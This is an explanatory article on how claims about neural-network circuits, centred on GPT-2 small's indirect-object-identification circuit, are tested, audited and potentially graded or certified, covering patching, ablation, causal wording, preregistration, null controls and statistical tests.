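# Grading and certifying interpretability findings: the checks a claimed circuit needs before it is reported

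## What a circuit claim is and what is being proposed

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers examine the parts of a trained network, alter them and watch what changes. A common result is a *circuit*, a small subset of the network's components or connections that the researchers claim produces a particular behaviour. Mechanistic Validity, an online framework for evaluating such claims, gives their general form as "component C implements computation T in model M".

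Anyone who wants to build on such a claim has to decide how much to trust it. The evidence may be a single score on one set of prompts, obtained after choices that another researcher might have made differently. Since 2025, several authors have proposed remedies, ranging from a required statement of assumptions to a formal grade. Understanding these proposals requires some familiarity with how researchers find and test circuits.

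The usual example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, performs a narrow task called indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. A finer measure is the *logit difference*, the model's raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the wrong name, which averaged 3.56. Most of the numbers below are changes in this difference.

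### How patching finds a circuit

The basic experiment, *activation patching*, uses pairs of prompts. The clean prompt is the sentence above, and the corrupted prompt keeps its grammar but no longer determines the answer. Wang and colleagues replaced the names with three unrelated random names, so that no name appeared twice. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) makes a smaller change, replacing only the second "John" with a third name such as "Sally", which leaves the model roughly undecided between Mary and John.

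The experimenter runs the model on the corrupted prompt and stores its activations, the internal values it computes. The experimenter then runs the model on the clean prompt, but replaces the value of one component or one connection with its stored value and lets everything downstream recompute. If the logit difference falls, that part was carrying information used for the task.

Much recent work patches connections, or *edges*. An edge runs from the output of one component to the input of a later one. The components are usually attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLPs, which process each position separately. Write *x* for the clean prompt, *x′* for the corrupted one and *Y* for the metric. The patching effect of an edge *e* is then

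S(e, x, x′) = Y(x, with e set to its value on x′) − Y(x).

Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 on the clean sentence and 2.0 after patching. The effect is −1.5, so the edge was raising the logit difference. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) use this form in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. They point out that other work often runs the experiment in reverse, putting a clean value into a corrupted run and measuring how much of the behaviour returns.

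A single pair of prompts only tells the experimenter about a single sentence, so the next step is to average over a dataset of *n* pairs:

Ŝ(e) = (1/n) × [S(e, x₁, x′₁) + … + S(e, xₙ, x′ₙ)].

Finally, the researcher turns the scores into a circuit by keeping every edge whose average effect exceeds some threshold, or a fixed number of the strongest edges. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits that held 1–2% of the edges and recovered at least 85% of the model's performance. They chose those percentages rather than deriving them from the network. Researchers also choose the prompts, the corruption and the metric, and changing any of these choices can produce a different set of edges.

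The original IOI search was less mechanical than this. Wang and colleagues traced attention heads backwards from the output with a variant of the method they called *path patching*, which replaces only what a head sends along chosen routes. This separates a head's direct influence from influence that passes through other heads. At the last word of the sentence, three heads caused a large drop in the logit difference when patched. They attended mostly to "Mary" and copied whatever they attended to, so they were named Name Mover Heads. Two other heads worked against the right answer. Wang and colleagues then looked for the heads that steer the Name Movers, found four, and investigated what those four depend on.

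Even here, the authors chose a cut-off. When they disabled all the Name Movers together, other heads took over the copying. The authors kept the eight with the strongest effect and called them Backup Name Mover Heads. Those eight make up almost a third of the published circuit, and a cut-off of six or ten would have been about as easy to defend.

Exact patching is slow. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges by Hanna and colleagues' count, and Méloux and colleagues estimate two runs of the model per edge per prompt, so 1,000 prompts would take about 65 million runs. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) presents *edge attribution patching* (EAP), which approximates the patching effect of every edge at once by multiplying the change in each edge's activation by the gradient of the metric. EAP needs only two forward passes and one backward pass per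 pair of prompts. The integrated-gradients version (EAP-IG), from Hanna and colleagues, averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean input, because the gradient at the clean input alone can be close to zero for an edge that matters.

The approximation can be rough. On a small model that completes Python documentation strings, Syed and colleagues compared EAP's scores with those from exact patching and found an R² of 0.27, so one set of scores explained about a quarter of the variation in the other. EAP still did well on their main test, which was recovering circuits that people had already found by hand. Readers of a paper that uses EAP should at least know that its edge scores are estimates of what exact patching would have shown.

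### Testing the circuit

To test whether a circuit produces a behavior, the experimenter has to switch off parts of the model, which is called *ablation*. There are three common forms. Zero ablation sets a component's output to 0. This can disrupt the rest of the model, since later components may rely on the usual value, and Wang and colleagues found the results noisy. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a reference set of prompts, which removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant. Resample ablation replaces the output with the component's value on another input, typically a corrupted version of the current prompt.

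Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, taking the averages over the prompts that had three unrelated names. They computed these averages separately for each sentence template to preserve grammatical information.

*Faithfulness* is how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything outside the circuit is ablated. The IOI circuit, which has 26 attention heads in seven classes, came within 0.46 of the full model's score of 3.56, so it achieved 87% of the model's performance. Hanna and colleagues use a slightly different score, (m − b′)/(b − b′), where *m* is the circuit's performance and *b* and *b′* are the full model's performance on clean and corrupted prompts. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the full model on corrupted prompts. Percentages from the two formulas are not always comparable.

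The IOI paper gives the size of its circuit as 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position. That figure doesn't count the MLPs, which the authors left switched on throughout. The paper also reports that the model cannot do the task at all when every MLP after the first layer is knocked out. Running the circuit "alone" therefore means running its 26 heads together with all the MLPs.

Faithfulness tests *sufficiency*, which means that the circuit produces the behaviour by itself. *Necessity* means that removing the circuit destroys the behaviour. *MechRL* (2026), which trains automated agents to find circuits, tests necessity by ablating the circuit from the full model and checking that the behaviour collapses. Neither property implies the other. For example, if a model contains two copies of a mechanism, either copy is sufficient but neither is necessary.

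In GPT-2 small, knocking out all the Name Mover Heads, which look like the most important part of the circuit, reduced the logit difference by only 5% because backup heads took over their role. A researcher who ran only this test would have concluded that the Name Movers hardly matter.

That discovery led Wang and colleagues to add two criteria. *Completeness* requires that the circuit and the model stay similar when the same heads are removed from both. *Minimality* requires that every head in the circuit make a difference in at least one such setting. The circuit passed the minimality test, though for some heads the difference was as small as 1% of the original logit difference. It passed the completeness test when they removed heads at random or one class at a time. But when they searched for the set of heads that produced the largest gap between the circuit and the model, the gap reached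 3.09, nearly as large as the whole effect under study. They report that the circuit fails the most challenging tests.

For comparison, they also built a cruder circuit without the backup heads and the heads that push against the correct answer. Its gap from the full model was 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the more detailed circuit. The cruder circuit therefore scores better on faithfulness, but the random and class-by-class removals showed that it was incomplete.

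The form of ablation matters too. Hanna and colleagues expected mean ablation and patching from corrupted prompts to give similar results. But Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* cites a 2024 re-test by Miller and colleagues in which the IOI circuit's score fell below 0.50 when resample ablation replaced mean ablation. If that result holds, a claim that a circuit is sufficient is incomplete unless it specifies the ablation used.

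### Four proposals

People use words like "standards", "auditing" and "certification" for at least four different requests: that authors disclose their assumptions, that they report stability figures, that someone grade the claim, and that an outside body certify it. One way to compare these requests is to ask what each would have added to the IOI paper.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, propose that a paper using causal language should disclose whether its claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, stress at least one of them, and explain how the conclusions would shift if they failed. In their worked example, the IOI paper would have listed three assumptions: that the circuit exhausts the model's routes for identifying the indirect object, that patching does not activate parallel circuits, and that the logit difference captures what matters about the behaviour.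 The published numbers would stay the same, but a reader would see at once that the backup heads bear on the second assumption. Lin and Liu say that the IOI paper never engaged with the worry about parallel pathways, which seems unfair given the backup heads and the completeness test. However, the paper does not present the assumption and that evidence together.

Disclosure does not show whether the same procedure would find the same circuit in a new sample of sentences. Méloux and colleagues propose that researchers routinely test this by redrawing the dataset at least 100 times, rerunning the discovery each time and reporting how much the circuits overlap. They tentatively suggest a threshold of 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1, for calling a circuit stable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, also includes stability among its five dimensions for evaluating interpretability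 methods. For the IOI circuit, this overlap score would show whether the procedure consistently finds the same 26 heads or picks different ones when the sentences change. It would not show that the heads do what is claimed, because a method with a consistent bias can return the same wrong circuit on every run.

A grade is a judgement over all the evidence together. Mechanistic Validity proposes five tiers, from "Proposed" to "Validated (within scope)", and places the IOI circuit, as originally evaluated, in the second. The grade depends on the current evidence, so the same 26 heads can move up or down as others run new experiments. Stability figures, controls and changes of ablation method can all inform a grade, but graders have to decide how much each should count, and they are likely to disagree about that.

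Third-party certification, in which an outside body confirms that a claim meets a standard, is the least developed of these ideas. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) come closest to proposing it in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, where they call for community-written guidelines that professional auditors could use. They do not design a certifying body, and they list the governance of the guidelines among the open problems. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) concludes that circuit evidence about the IOI task would not satisfy a conformity assessment body, the kind of organisation that checks high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act.

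"Certify" also has a mathematical meaning, which is easy to confuse with an auditor's approval. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examines which circuit claims a finite number of experiments can certify. One working example is enough to certify that some circuit of at most *k* components suffices, but certifying that no smaller circuit suffices means ruling out every smaller circuit, which takes as much work as all those tests combined. A *stability certificate* is also a mathematical guarantee, in this case that a circuit will not change under a limited number of edits to the dataset. A researcher can produce either kind of guarantee without an outside body.

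## Describing a mechanism and confirming it

Disclosure, stability figures, grades and certification all require a claim precise enough to check. Researchers can make a modest claim or a bold one from the same patching experiment, so before they report a circuit, they have to choose a claim that the experiment can support.

### One finding in four wordings

Take the Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small, which attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it. A researcher could report them in four ways:

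1. Across IOI sentences, the more these heads attend to a name, the higher the model scores that name.
2. Patching these heads with values from corrupted prompts lowers the logit difference, on average, over the prompts tested.
3. For this particular sentence, the model would have answered "John" if these heads had held their corrupted values.
4. The model works out which name appears only once, and these heads copy that name to the output.

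The first three correspond to the rungs of *Pearl's ladder*, in which the computer scientist Judea Pearl ranks causal questions from association to intervention to counterfactual. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply the ladder to interpretability and argue that evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the rung above.

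An activation *h* is correlated with the model's output *y* when p(y | h) differs from p(y), so knowing *h* helps to predict *y*. Researchers can establish this by recording the model without intervening on it, often with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict some property from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may never use it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a parallel in human vision. Researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object.

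The second wording concerns p(y | do(h := h̃)), where "do" marks that the experimenter has set *h* to *h̃*. Patching and ablation provide direct evidence for this kind of claim, for the ablation, prompts and metric used. Joshi and colleagues use the example of a model refusing harmful requests. If changing the activations at one layer changes how often the model refuses, they accept that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism or that the result extends to new ways of tricking the model.

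An average does not establish the third wording, the counterfactual claim, because a mean drop in the logit difference could come from a large drop on half the sentences and none on the rest. Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable in current practice. That seems too pessimistic for a network whose weights are available, because a researcher can run the same sentence with and without the change.

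The harder part of claiming what would happen if certain heads were off is specifying what stays fixed. Knocking out the Name Movers barely lowers the logit difference if the backup heads can respond. Freezing the backup heads at their original values would presumably produce a much larger fall. Both experiments test what happens when the Name Movers are off, so researchers have to state which one their claim refers to.

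The fourth wording adds what the heads do and how they work together. The logit difference could fall after removing a head that copies the right name, a head that suppresses the wrong one, or a head whose absence only disrupts later heads. Hu and colleagues describe the same problem in zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one brain region stops a bird from singing because it also disrupts circuits downstream, but birds with permanent damage to that region recover their song.

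Hu and colleagues ask researchers to state the operation they think a component performs, then predict which later quantities should change and which should not. Showing how components depend on each other takes further experiments. In mice preparing a movement, activity recovered after experimenters silenced one side of a motor area, but when they silenced both sides, it did not recover during the delay before the movement. It took both experiments to show that either side could maintain the preparation and restore the other.

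### Two audits of published claims

The result of an experiment on the right rung may still fit several mechanisms. Each method has its own *identification assumptions*, the conditions that must hold for a result to single out the claimed mechanism. Sparse autoencoders, for example, re-describe a model's activations as a large set of features, few of them active at once. A causal claim about one of these features assumes that the model itself computes with them and that they are not just one of several equally good descriptions. This is hard to take for granted, because Lin and Liu cite an experiment by Leask and colleagues in which about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data.

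Lin and Liu's main complaint is that papers report a good score when they should state an assumption. Their best example is Makelov and colleagues' study of patching within a *subspace*, a set of directions in a layer's activations. Patching the direction thought to carry a feature changed behaviour as expected, but so did activating a direction at right angles to it. The first result, however strong, therefore did not show that the model used the feature direction.

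To see how common this is, Lin and Liu chose ten papers spanning circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing, and one coder scored them. None had a separate section on identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part. The coder judged that none contained a falsifiability test and that three had a partial sensitivity analysis. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as causal support without separating the score from the assumptions, and three more did so with caveats.

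Some of this coding is harsh. The IOI paper received a "no" for falsifiability, although Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit failed the hardest tests of completeness, which Lin and Liu list among the assumptions that patching relies on.

The extension to 30 papers adds less evidence than its size suggests. Two coders again found no dedicated assumptions sections, and they counted 19 or 26 papers that substituted a score for an assumption, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, and an abstract would rarely show whether the main text has an assumptions section. Their agreement on whether papers disclosed assumptions was also low, with a Cohen's κ of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Lin and Liu take this as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but it could equally mean that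 abstracts contain too little information to judge. The finding from the ten papers, that readers would have had to assemble the assumptions themselves, is firmer.

Joshi and colleagues audited how papers word their claims. They took 186 claims from 50 papers and rated each one twice on Pearl's causal ladder, once for the method behind it and once for the language used. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, did the main annotation with human oversight. Of the 185 claims with a valid score, 53.5% were worded above their evidence, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 44% to 63%. Most of these were one rung too high, typically a patching result that the paper described as "the circuit". Of all claims, 12.4% were two rungs too high, such as a probe result reported as something the model "encodes". Circuit-discovery papers had the highest average rate of overstatement, 64%. Overstatement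 was no worse in abstracts than in the rest of the papers.

These figures depend heavily on what the annotators took ordinary words to mean:

- The codebook puts "encodes" on the top rung, while the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer to authors puts it on the bottom one.
- "The circuit" counted as a claim that no other circuit exists, even if the authors meant only the one they had found.
- A hedge such as "may encode" did not lower a claim's rung.
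- The top rung combines the third and fourth wordings above, so a claim about one sentence and a claim about an entire algorithm can receive the same score.

When Joshi and colleagues reclassified 12 claims whose gap rested only on such conventions, the share fell to 47.0%. They also gave the same codebook to other language models, which produced figures from 34% to 66%. Opus 4.5 itself produced 41.9% when run from a fixed prompt instead of in an interactive session. Across seven models, agreement on the rung of the wording was 0.56 on Krippendorff's α, another measure on which 1 is perfect. This was below the threshold of 0.6 that the researchers had set beforehand. Humans adjudicated only about 25 claims.

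The audit shows that strong wording is common but doesn't establish precisely how common. It also doesn't show that the findings are wrong. One paper in the calibration set described its algorithm in stronger terms than its evidence supported, yet several groups had replicated its results. Joshi and colleagues ask readers not to use the rate of strong wording as evidence against the field's findings. An author can easily fix most of the problem by writing "a circuit" instead of "the circuit" and naming the ablation and the prompts in the same sentence as the result.

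### From description to confirmation

A carefully worded claim may still hold only for the data that suggested it. A circuit search will keep some edges that scored well by luck on its prompts, so the circuit will tend to score better on those prompts than on new ones. The researcher may also have tried several metrics and thresholds and chosen those that gave the clearest picture. Asiaee (2026) notes in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* that papers usually summarise an intervention experiment with a single number, even when the researcher watched the evaluation as it ran or steered it towards suspected failures. From that number alone, a reader can't tell whether an effect is stable or a product of those choices.

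Confirming a mechanism requires a prediction fixed in advance, data not used in the discovery, and a test that a false claim could fail. *Preregistration* means recording the prediction and planned analysis before seeing the test data.

In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud turns these requirements into a pipeline called Predict-Intervene-Validate. In the first stage, the researcher derives a prediction from the proposed mechanism, registers it, and tests it blind on models that did not exist when the prediction was made. In the second, the researcher intervenes on the mechanism, using controls, and checks how the effect varies with the intervention's strength. In the third, the researcher freezes every setting and tests whether the claim still holds under different conditions. A model that keeps performing well under those conditions may have switched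 to another mechanism, so its performance alone would not confirm the claim.

Bugaud tried the pipeline on Elman networks, a simple kind of recurrent network, and on a mechanism involving internal dimensions that do not vary with the input. The blind prediction covered 300 newly trained networks and reached an AUROC of 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. At the preregistered cut-off, 97.8% of its positive predictions were correct, and it found 92.0% of the true cases. Interventions on the mechanism caused the predicted failure all 393 times, and the claim held in all 160 cases tested at 12.5 times the original scale.

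Bugaud also tested 15 candidate hypotheses against preregistered thresholds, and 13 failed. This suggests that the perfect scores did not come from tests that any hypothesis would pass.

The pipeline is designed for claims about a population of models, such as Elman networks, which take so little compute that researchers can train hundreds of them. The IOI circuit is a claim about one model, GPT-2 small. A researcher could register a prediction about the circuit and test it on new names and sentence templates, which would confirm the claim for GPT-2 small but not for other models trained in the same way.

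### Setting the bar beforehand

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, gives a more detailed example of thresholds set before the analysis, including one that the model missed. McCann trained a two-layer transformer with 104,448 parameters on sequences of three kinds of bracket. At each position, the network outputs the bracket's type, the nesting depth and whether the sequence is still valid. The framework uses four thresholds to compare the trained network with a proposed specification of how it works.

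| Bar | What it compares | Threshold | Result on the original network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Output probabilities, by average KL divergence | below 0.0001 | missed, at 1.74 times the threshold |
| Parametric | Weights, by largest mean squared error after alignment | below 0.001 | zero by construction |
| Causal | Predicted and measured effects of patching each component | correlation above 0.99 | passed trivially |
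| Predictive | Predicted and measured losses from ablating each component | correlation above 0.99 | passed trivially |

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when they match. The network missed the threshold by a stated amount. Without that threshold, McCann could have described the behavioural result as near-perfect agreement.

The passes are less impressive, as McCann explains. The plan was to predict patch effects with attribution patching, the kind of gradient approximation behind EAP. On the trained bracket networks, those predictions correlated negatively with the measured effects in three of five training runs, and the best run reached only 0.585. On a converged Pythia-70m, a small public language model, the correlation was 0.05. This should worry anyone who reports a circuit from EAP scores alone. McCann then switched to integrated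 gradients, applied to one component at a time, which is mathematically equal to the mean-ablation effect apart from small numerical error. The correlations rose above 0.9995, but they now tested only whether the software had done the calculation correctly.

Two other parts of the plan changed. McCann replaced a planned compiled specification with one built from the trained network's own weights, which is why the result on the parametric bar is zero. McCann also dropped a training penalty that would have made the behavioural bar impossible to meet, and calls this the project's one deviation from the plan, but there were others. The thresholds stayed fixed, but what was measured against them changed. A researcher who registers a threshold therefore also has to fix the predictor and the object of comparison, and ask beforehand whether a wrong account of the mechanism would miss the bar.

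The causal and predictive bars became real tests when McCann used one network's specification to predict component effects in networks trained from other random seeds. The correlations fell to between 0.52 and 0.69, and the specification failed the parametric, causal and predictive bars. McCann then proposed that the networks compute the same function in internal coordinates that differ by a rotation. Because this explanation came after the failure, it needed separate evidence, which McCann looked for in nine independently trained Pythia-70m models. Fitting a rotation between two of these models allowed a sparse autoencoder trained on one to reconstruct the other's activations almost as well as its own.

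### Checking an algorithm step by step

The fourth wording, that a model runs a particular algorithm, needs a test for each step as well as for the answer. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, define what such a test would be. They divide the network into a sequence of components and write the proposed algorithm as a program with the same number of steps. One function, α, translates the network's activations into the program's symbols, and another, γ, translates symbols back into activations. A valid interpretation has to satisfy four axioms:

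- *Prefix equivalence*: after the network and the program have both run their first *i* steps from the same input, the translated activations match the program's symbols.
- *Component equivalence*: when step *i* of the program starts from the network's own translated state, its result matches the network's next state.
- *Prefix replaceability*: if the program runs the first *i* steps and the network finishes from the translated result, the final output stays the same.
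- *Component replaceability*: if the program replaces only step *i*, the final output stays the same.

Each axiom has to hold with probability at least 1 − ε on inputs from a stated distribution. The first, for example, requires

Pr[α(network after *i* steps on *x*) = program after *i* steps on *x*] ≥ 1 − ε.

The researcher estimates ε by counting violations on test inputs and reports the upper end of a confidence interval. The prefix axioms are needed because errors accumulate. If each of ten steps is wrong on 5% of inputs, the full chain could be wrong on half of the inputs.

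Palumbo and colleagues tested the axioms on a small transformer that decides whether a logical formula can be true. Each formula has ten clauses and up to five true-or-false variables, and the model was right 99.76% of the time. They concluded that its first block reads the clauses and that 34 neurons in its second block check the formula against possible assignments of true and false. They described those neurons in two ways. In the simpler description, a neuron switches on when at least one assignment on a given list makes the formula true. The other uses decision trees, which can also capture cases where a satisfying assignment lowers the neuron's activity.

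The simpler description was better at preserving the model's answers, with an ε of 0.3% against 1.3% for the decision trees. But it was much worse at predicting which neurons were on, with an ε of 31% against 18%. A researcher who checked only the outputs would have preferred the description that matched the model's internals less well. Circuit papers usually measure faithfulness with this kind of output check.

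The axioms still leave the analyst much freedom in choosing the translation rules. For the first block, the match was perfect on the test set if "A or B" counted as the same clause as "B or A", but ε rose to 85% if the order mattered. Ignoring order is reasonable here because order makes no logical difference and barely affects the second block. Palumbo and colleagues also applied the axioms to an existing account of a model that does modular addition. The account passed almost perfectly when they treated internal values with the same downstream effects as equal, but one component failed on every input when they instead rounded the values to one decimal place. A paper that uses these tests has to report the translation rules next to ε.

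### When any algorithm fits

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that a test of whether a network implements an algorithm becomes uninformative if researchers have enough freedom in how they match the algorithm's variables to the network's activations. The paper studies *causal abstraction*, a framework in which a network implements an algorithm if interventions on the network correspond to interventions on the algorithm's variables. An *alignment map* locates those variables in the activations. The usual score is *interchange intervention accuracy*. To measure it, the experimenter replaces the part of the activations that supposedly holds a variable with its value from another input, then checks how often the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts.

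Sutter and colleagues prove that if the alignment map can be any reversible function, any algorithm can be matched perfectly to any network under five assumptions:

- the possible inputs are countable
- no layer loses information about the input
- every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output
- the network is large enough for its parts to follow the order of the algorithm's steps
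- the network solves the task.

Roughly, if a layer's activations still differ for every input, a flexible enough map can extract a "variable" from them whether or not the network computes it. The map can also provide a replacement activation that produces the answer the algorithm requires.

Their experiments suggest that the problem also arises in practice. On the IOI task, they tested an algorithm whose one internal variable records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. With flexible non-linear maps, the algorithm perfectly fitted randomly initialised Pythia models, which had learned nothing. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia, a sufficiently complex map scored almost perfectly throughout training, even though the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only once training had finished.

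These scores came from held-out test data, so fresh data alone would not have exposed the problem. The test did not meet the third requirement for confirmation, because an untrained model could pass it.

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but Sutter and colleagues stress that it does not guarantee that anyone can learn the map from limited data or that the map will work on unseen inputs. In their experiments on a smaller network, one algorithm stayed near 50% even with a non-linear map, apparently because the map was not powerful enough. The objection applies when a researcher searches for a map between the algorithm and the activations. It is weak against a plain claim that patching certain heads changes the output, since those heads are fixed parts of the model and the researcher learns no map.

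Restricting the search to linear maps avoids the trivial result, but it assumes the model stores the relevant information linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that models store some information nonlinearly, and offer no principled rule for how complex a map may be. A researcher who claims a model runs an algorithm should therefore list the permitted maps among the identification assumptions and report the score the same search achieves on an untrained copy of the network.

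## Null controls and specificity

A *null control* repeats the same procedure where the claimed mechanism is absent, for example by running a search on an untrained network. If the null result is nearly as good as the real one, the finding lacks *specificity*, because a comparable disturbance unrelated to the claimed mechanism would have produced a similar number.

Suppose a researcher ablates the 26 heads of the IOI circuit and the logit difference collapses. This could be because the heads identify the indirect object, as claimed, but it could also be because ablating any 26 heads has the same effect, or because the model needs these heads for all text. Each alternative explanation calls for a different control. The table lists five controls, roughly from the easiest to pass to the hardest.

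| Control | What the null shares with the real finding | False finding it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Random circuit of the same size | The model, the task and the number of edges | A circuit that scores well only because of its size |
| Components matched on layer and general importance | The above, plus depth in the network and overall influence on the output | Components that matter for producing any fluent text |
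| Untrained or weight-shuffled network | The architecture, the data and the whole search procedure | An explanation that the method would produce for any network |
| Unrelated task | The trained model and the circuit itself | A circuit that the model needs for everything it does |
| Direction fitted to scrambled labels | The trained model, the data, the layer, the fitting procedure and the edit | An effect of fitting and editing a direction, whatever the direction represents |

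The ranking is loose because each control catches a different mistake and some controls apply only to some claims. For example, a circuit made of whole attention heads has no fitted direction to scramble.

An unrelated task is the simplest control to add. GPT-2 small also has a published circuit for the "greater-than" task, in which the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. A researcher can ablate the IOI heads and check whether the model still does this. If it doesn't, the heads do something broader than identifying indirect objects. Two tasks can share a component, so this wouldn't necessarily refute the circuit, but the researcher would have to word the claim more broadly.

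### Testing a circuit against random ones

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) built a set of statistical tests for circuits in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, and later work extends these tests. Each test begins with a *null hypothesis*, a default claim that the data may contradict. The researcher rejects this claim if data at least as extreme as those observed would occur less than 5% of the time when the claim is true.

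The researchers tested six circuits. Two came from Tracr, a tool that compiles a program into the weights of a transformer, so they knew the correct circuits. Other researchers had found the remaining four by hand in trained models: the IOI and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small, and two circuits in very small transformers, an induction circuit that continues repeated sequences and a circuit that completes Python documentation strings.

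Three of the tests describe an ideal circuit:

- *Equivalence.* The null hypothesis is that the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outscore each other on a random prompt: |P(circuit scores higher) − ½| < ε. Shi and colleagues set ε to 0.1, so the circuit should win on between 40% and 60% of prompts. The test counts its wins.
- *Independence.* The null hypothesis is that, with the circuit knocked out, the rest of the model scores independently of the full model. The test measures the statistical dependence between the two sets of scores, then shuffles the pairing many times to see how much dependence arises by chance. If the real dependence is much larger, the rest of the model still holds information about the task.
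- *Minimality.* For each edge, the test measures how much the circuit's score changes when the edge is removed. For comparison, it adds a random path to the circuit and removes one of the new edges, which presumably did nothing useful. The null hypothesis is that removing the real edge has the larger effect more than 90% of the time. If the researchers can reject this for any edge, after correcting for the number of edges tested, the circuit contains an unnecessary edge.

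A circuit passes these tests when they fail to reject the null hypothesis, so a small sample makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real flaw. The equivalence test also counts how often the circuit outscores the model but ignores by how much. A circuit that scores slightly below the model on every prompt therefore fails, while one that scores far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the other half passes.

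The two compiled circuits behaved as expected. Of the four circuits from trained models, the induction circuit passed the independence and minimality tests, and the docstring circuit passed only the minimality test. The IOI and greater-than circuits passed none of the three tests. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the edges in the greater-than circuit and about a fifth of those in the IOI circuit without making either circuit less faithful.

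Shi and colleagues tested individual edges against randomly chosen edges, which gives readers a baseline for judging a small effect. The IOI circuit had passed the original paper's looser minimality test, which included no such comparison.

Two further tests compare the whole circuit with random circuits. Shi and colleagues built each random circuit by taking random walks through the model from input to output and combining the paths until the circuit reached a chosen size. They drew 100 random circuits for each comparison. For *sufficiency*, the null hypothesis is that the published circuit is more faithful than a random one at most 90% of the time. Passing requires rejecting this hypothesis, which is harder with a small sample.

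All four circuits did well on sufficiency. The induction and docstring circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 30% of the model, and the IOI and greater-than circuits outperformed random circuits containing 90% of it. The IOI circuit fails every test of an ideal circuit, but it is clearly not a random part of GPT-2 small. This control is less informative when the published circuit is large.

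The *partial necessity* test checks whether knocking out the published circuit does more damage than knocking out a random circuit of the same size. It did for all four published circuits when the random circuits used only edges outside the published one, but not always when they could use any edge in the model.

The researchers also found that knocking out the IOI or greater-than circuit did more damage than knocking out the entire model when they ablated with values from corrupted prompts, but not when they used zero ablation. They conclude that the damage from a knock-out is not enough to judge a circuit, particularly with corrupted prompts.

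These tests were a large improvement on reporting a faithfulness score alone, but a random circuit is a weak baseline. Researchers find circuits by looking for edges that affect the output, so their circuits should outperform randomly chosen edges even if the account of what those edges do is wrong. The tests also don't repeat the search that found the published circuit, so they can't show whether the same search would have found an equally convincing circuit in a network with no mechanism.

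### Finding explanations in untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) argues that interpretability methods find explanations where none exist. It cites earlier studies in which maps of the important pixels in an image still looked plausible after the experimenters randomised the network's weights, and others in which sparse autoencoders found apparently meaningful features in untrained transformers. Exhaustive searches of toy models have also found circuits in random networks.

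Their own example uses BERT, a language model from Google, with random weights, so the network had learned nothing. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and compared its activations with whether each review was positive or negative. Several directions in the activations still correlated with sentiment at the usual 5% significance level, and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than chance.

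The correlations are easy to dismiss because Méloux and colleagues deliberately did not correct for multiple tests, and they expect that doing so would remove the correlations. The probe's accuracy is harder to dismiss. A random network still turns different words into different vectors, so its activations presumably preserve which words a review contains. A probe can then learn that "awful" goes with negative reviews. Its accuracy is real, but it comes mostly from the probe and the input.

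To separate what the network learned from what a probe can extract anyway, the researcher applies the same method to many randomised copies of the network. If *B* is the number of copies and *k* is the number that score at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

If 7 of 100 untrained networks match the trained one, p is 8/101, or about 0.08. The number of untrained networks limits how small p can be.

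Méloux and colleagues used 1,000 sentences to compare probes on trained BERT with probes on 100 randomised copies. Probes on every layer of the trained model predicted sentiment far better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the randomised copies. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the randomised copies.

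These results show only that high probe accuracy in BERT's other layers was not evidence that training had put the information there. They do not show that those layers lack the information. In the sentiment experiment, BERT's advantage over random networks grew in the later layers, though it never reached significance. In the parts-of-speech experiment, much of the information was already available from the words themselves.

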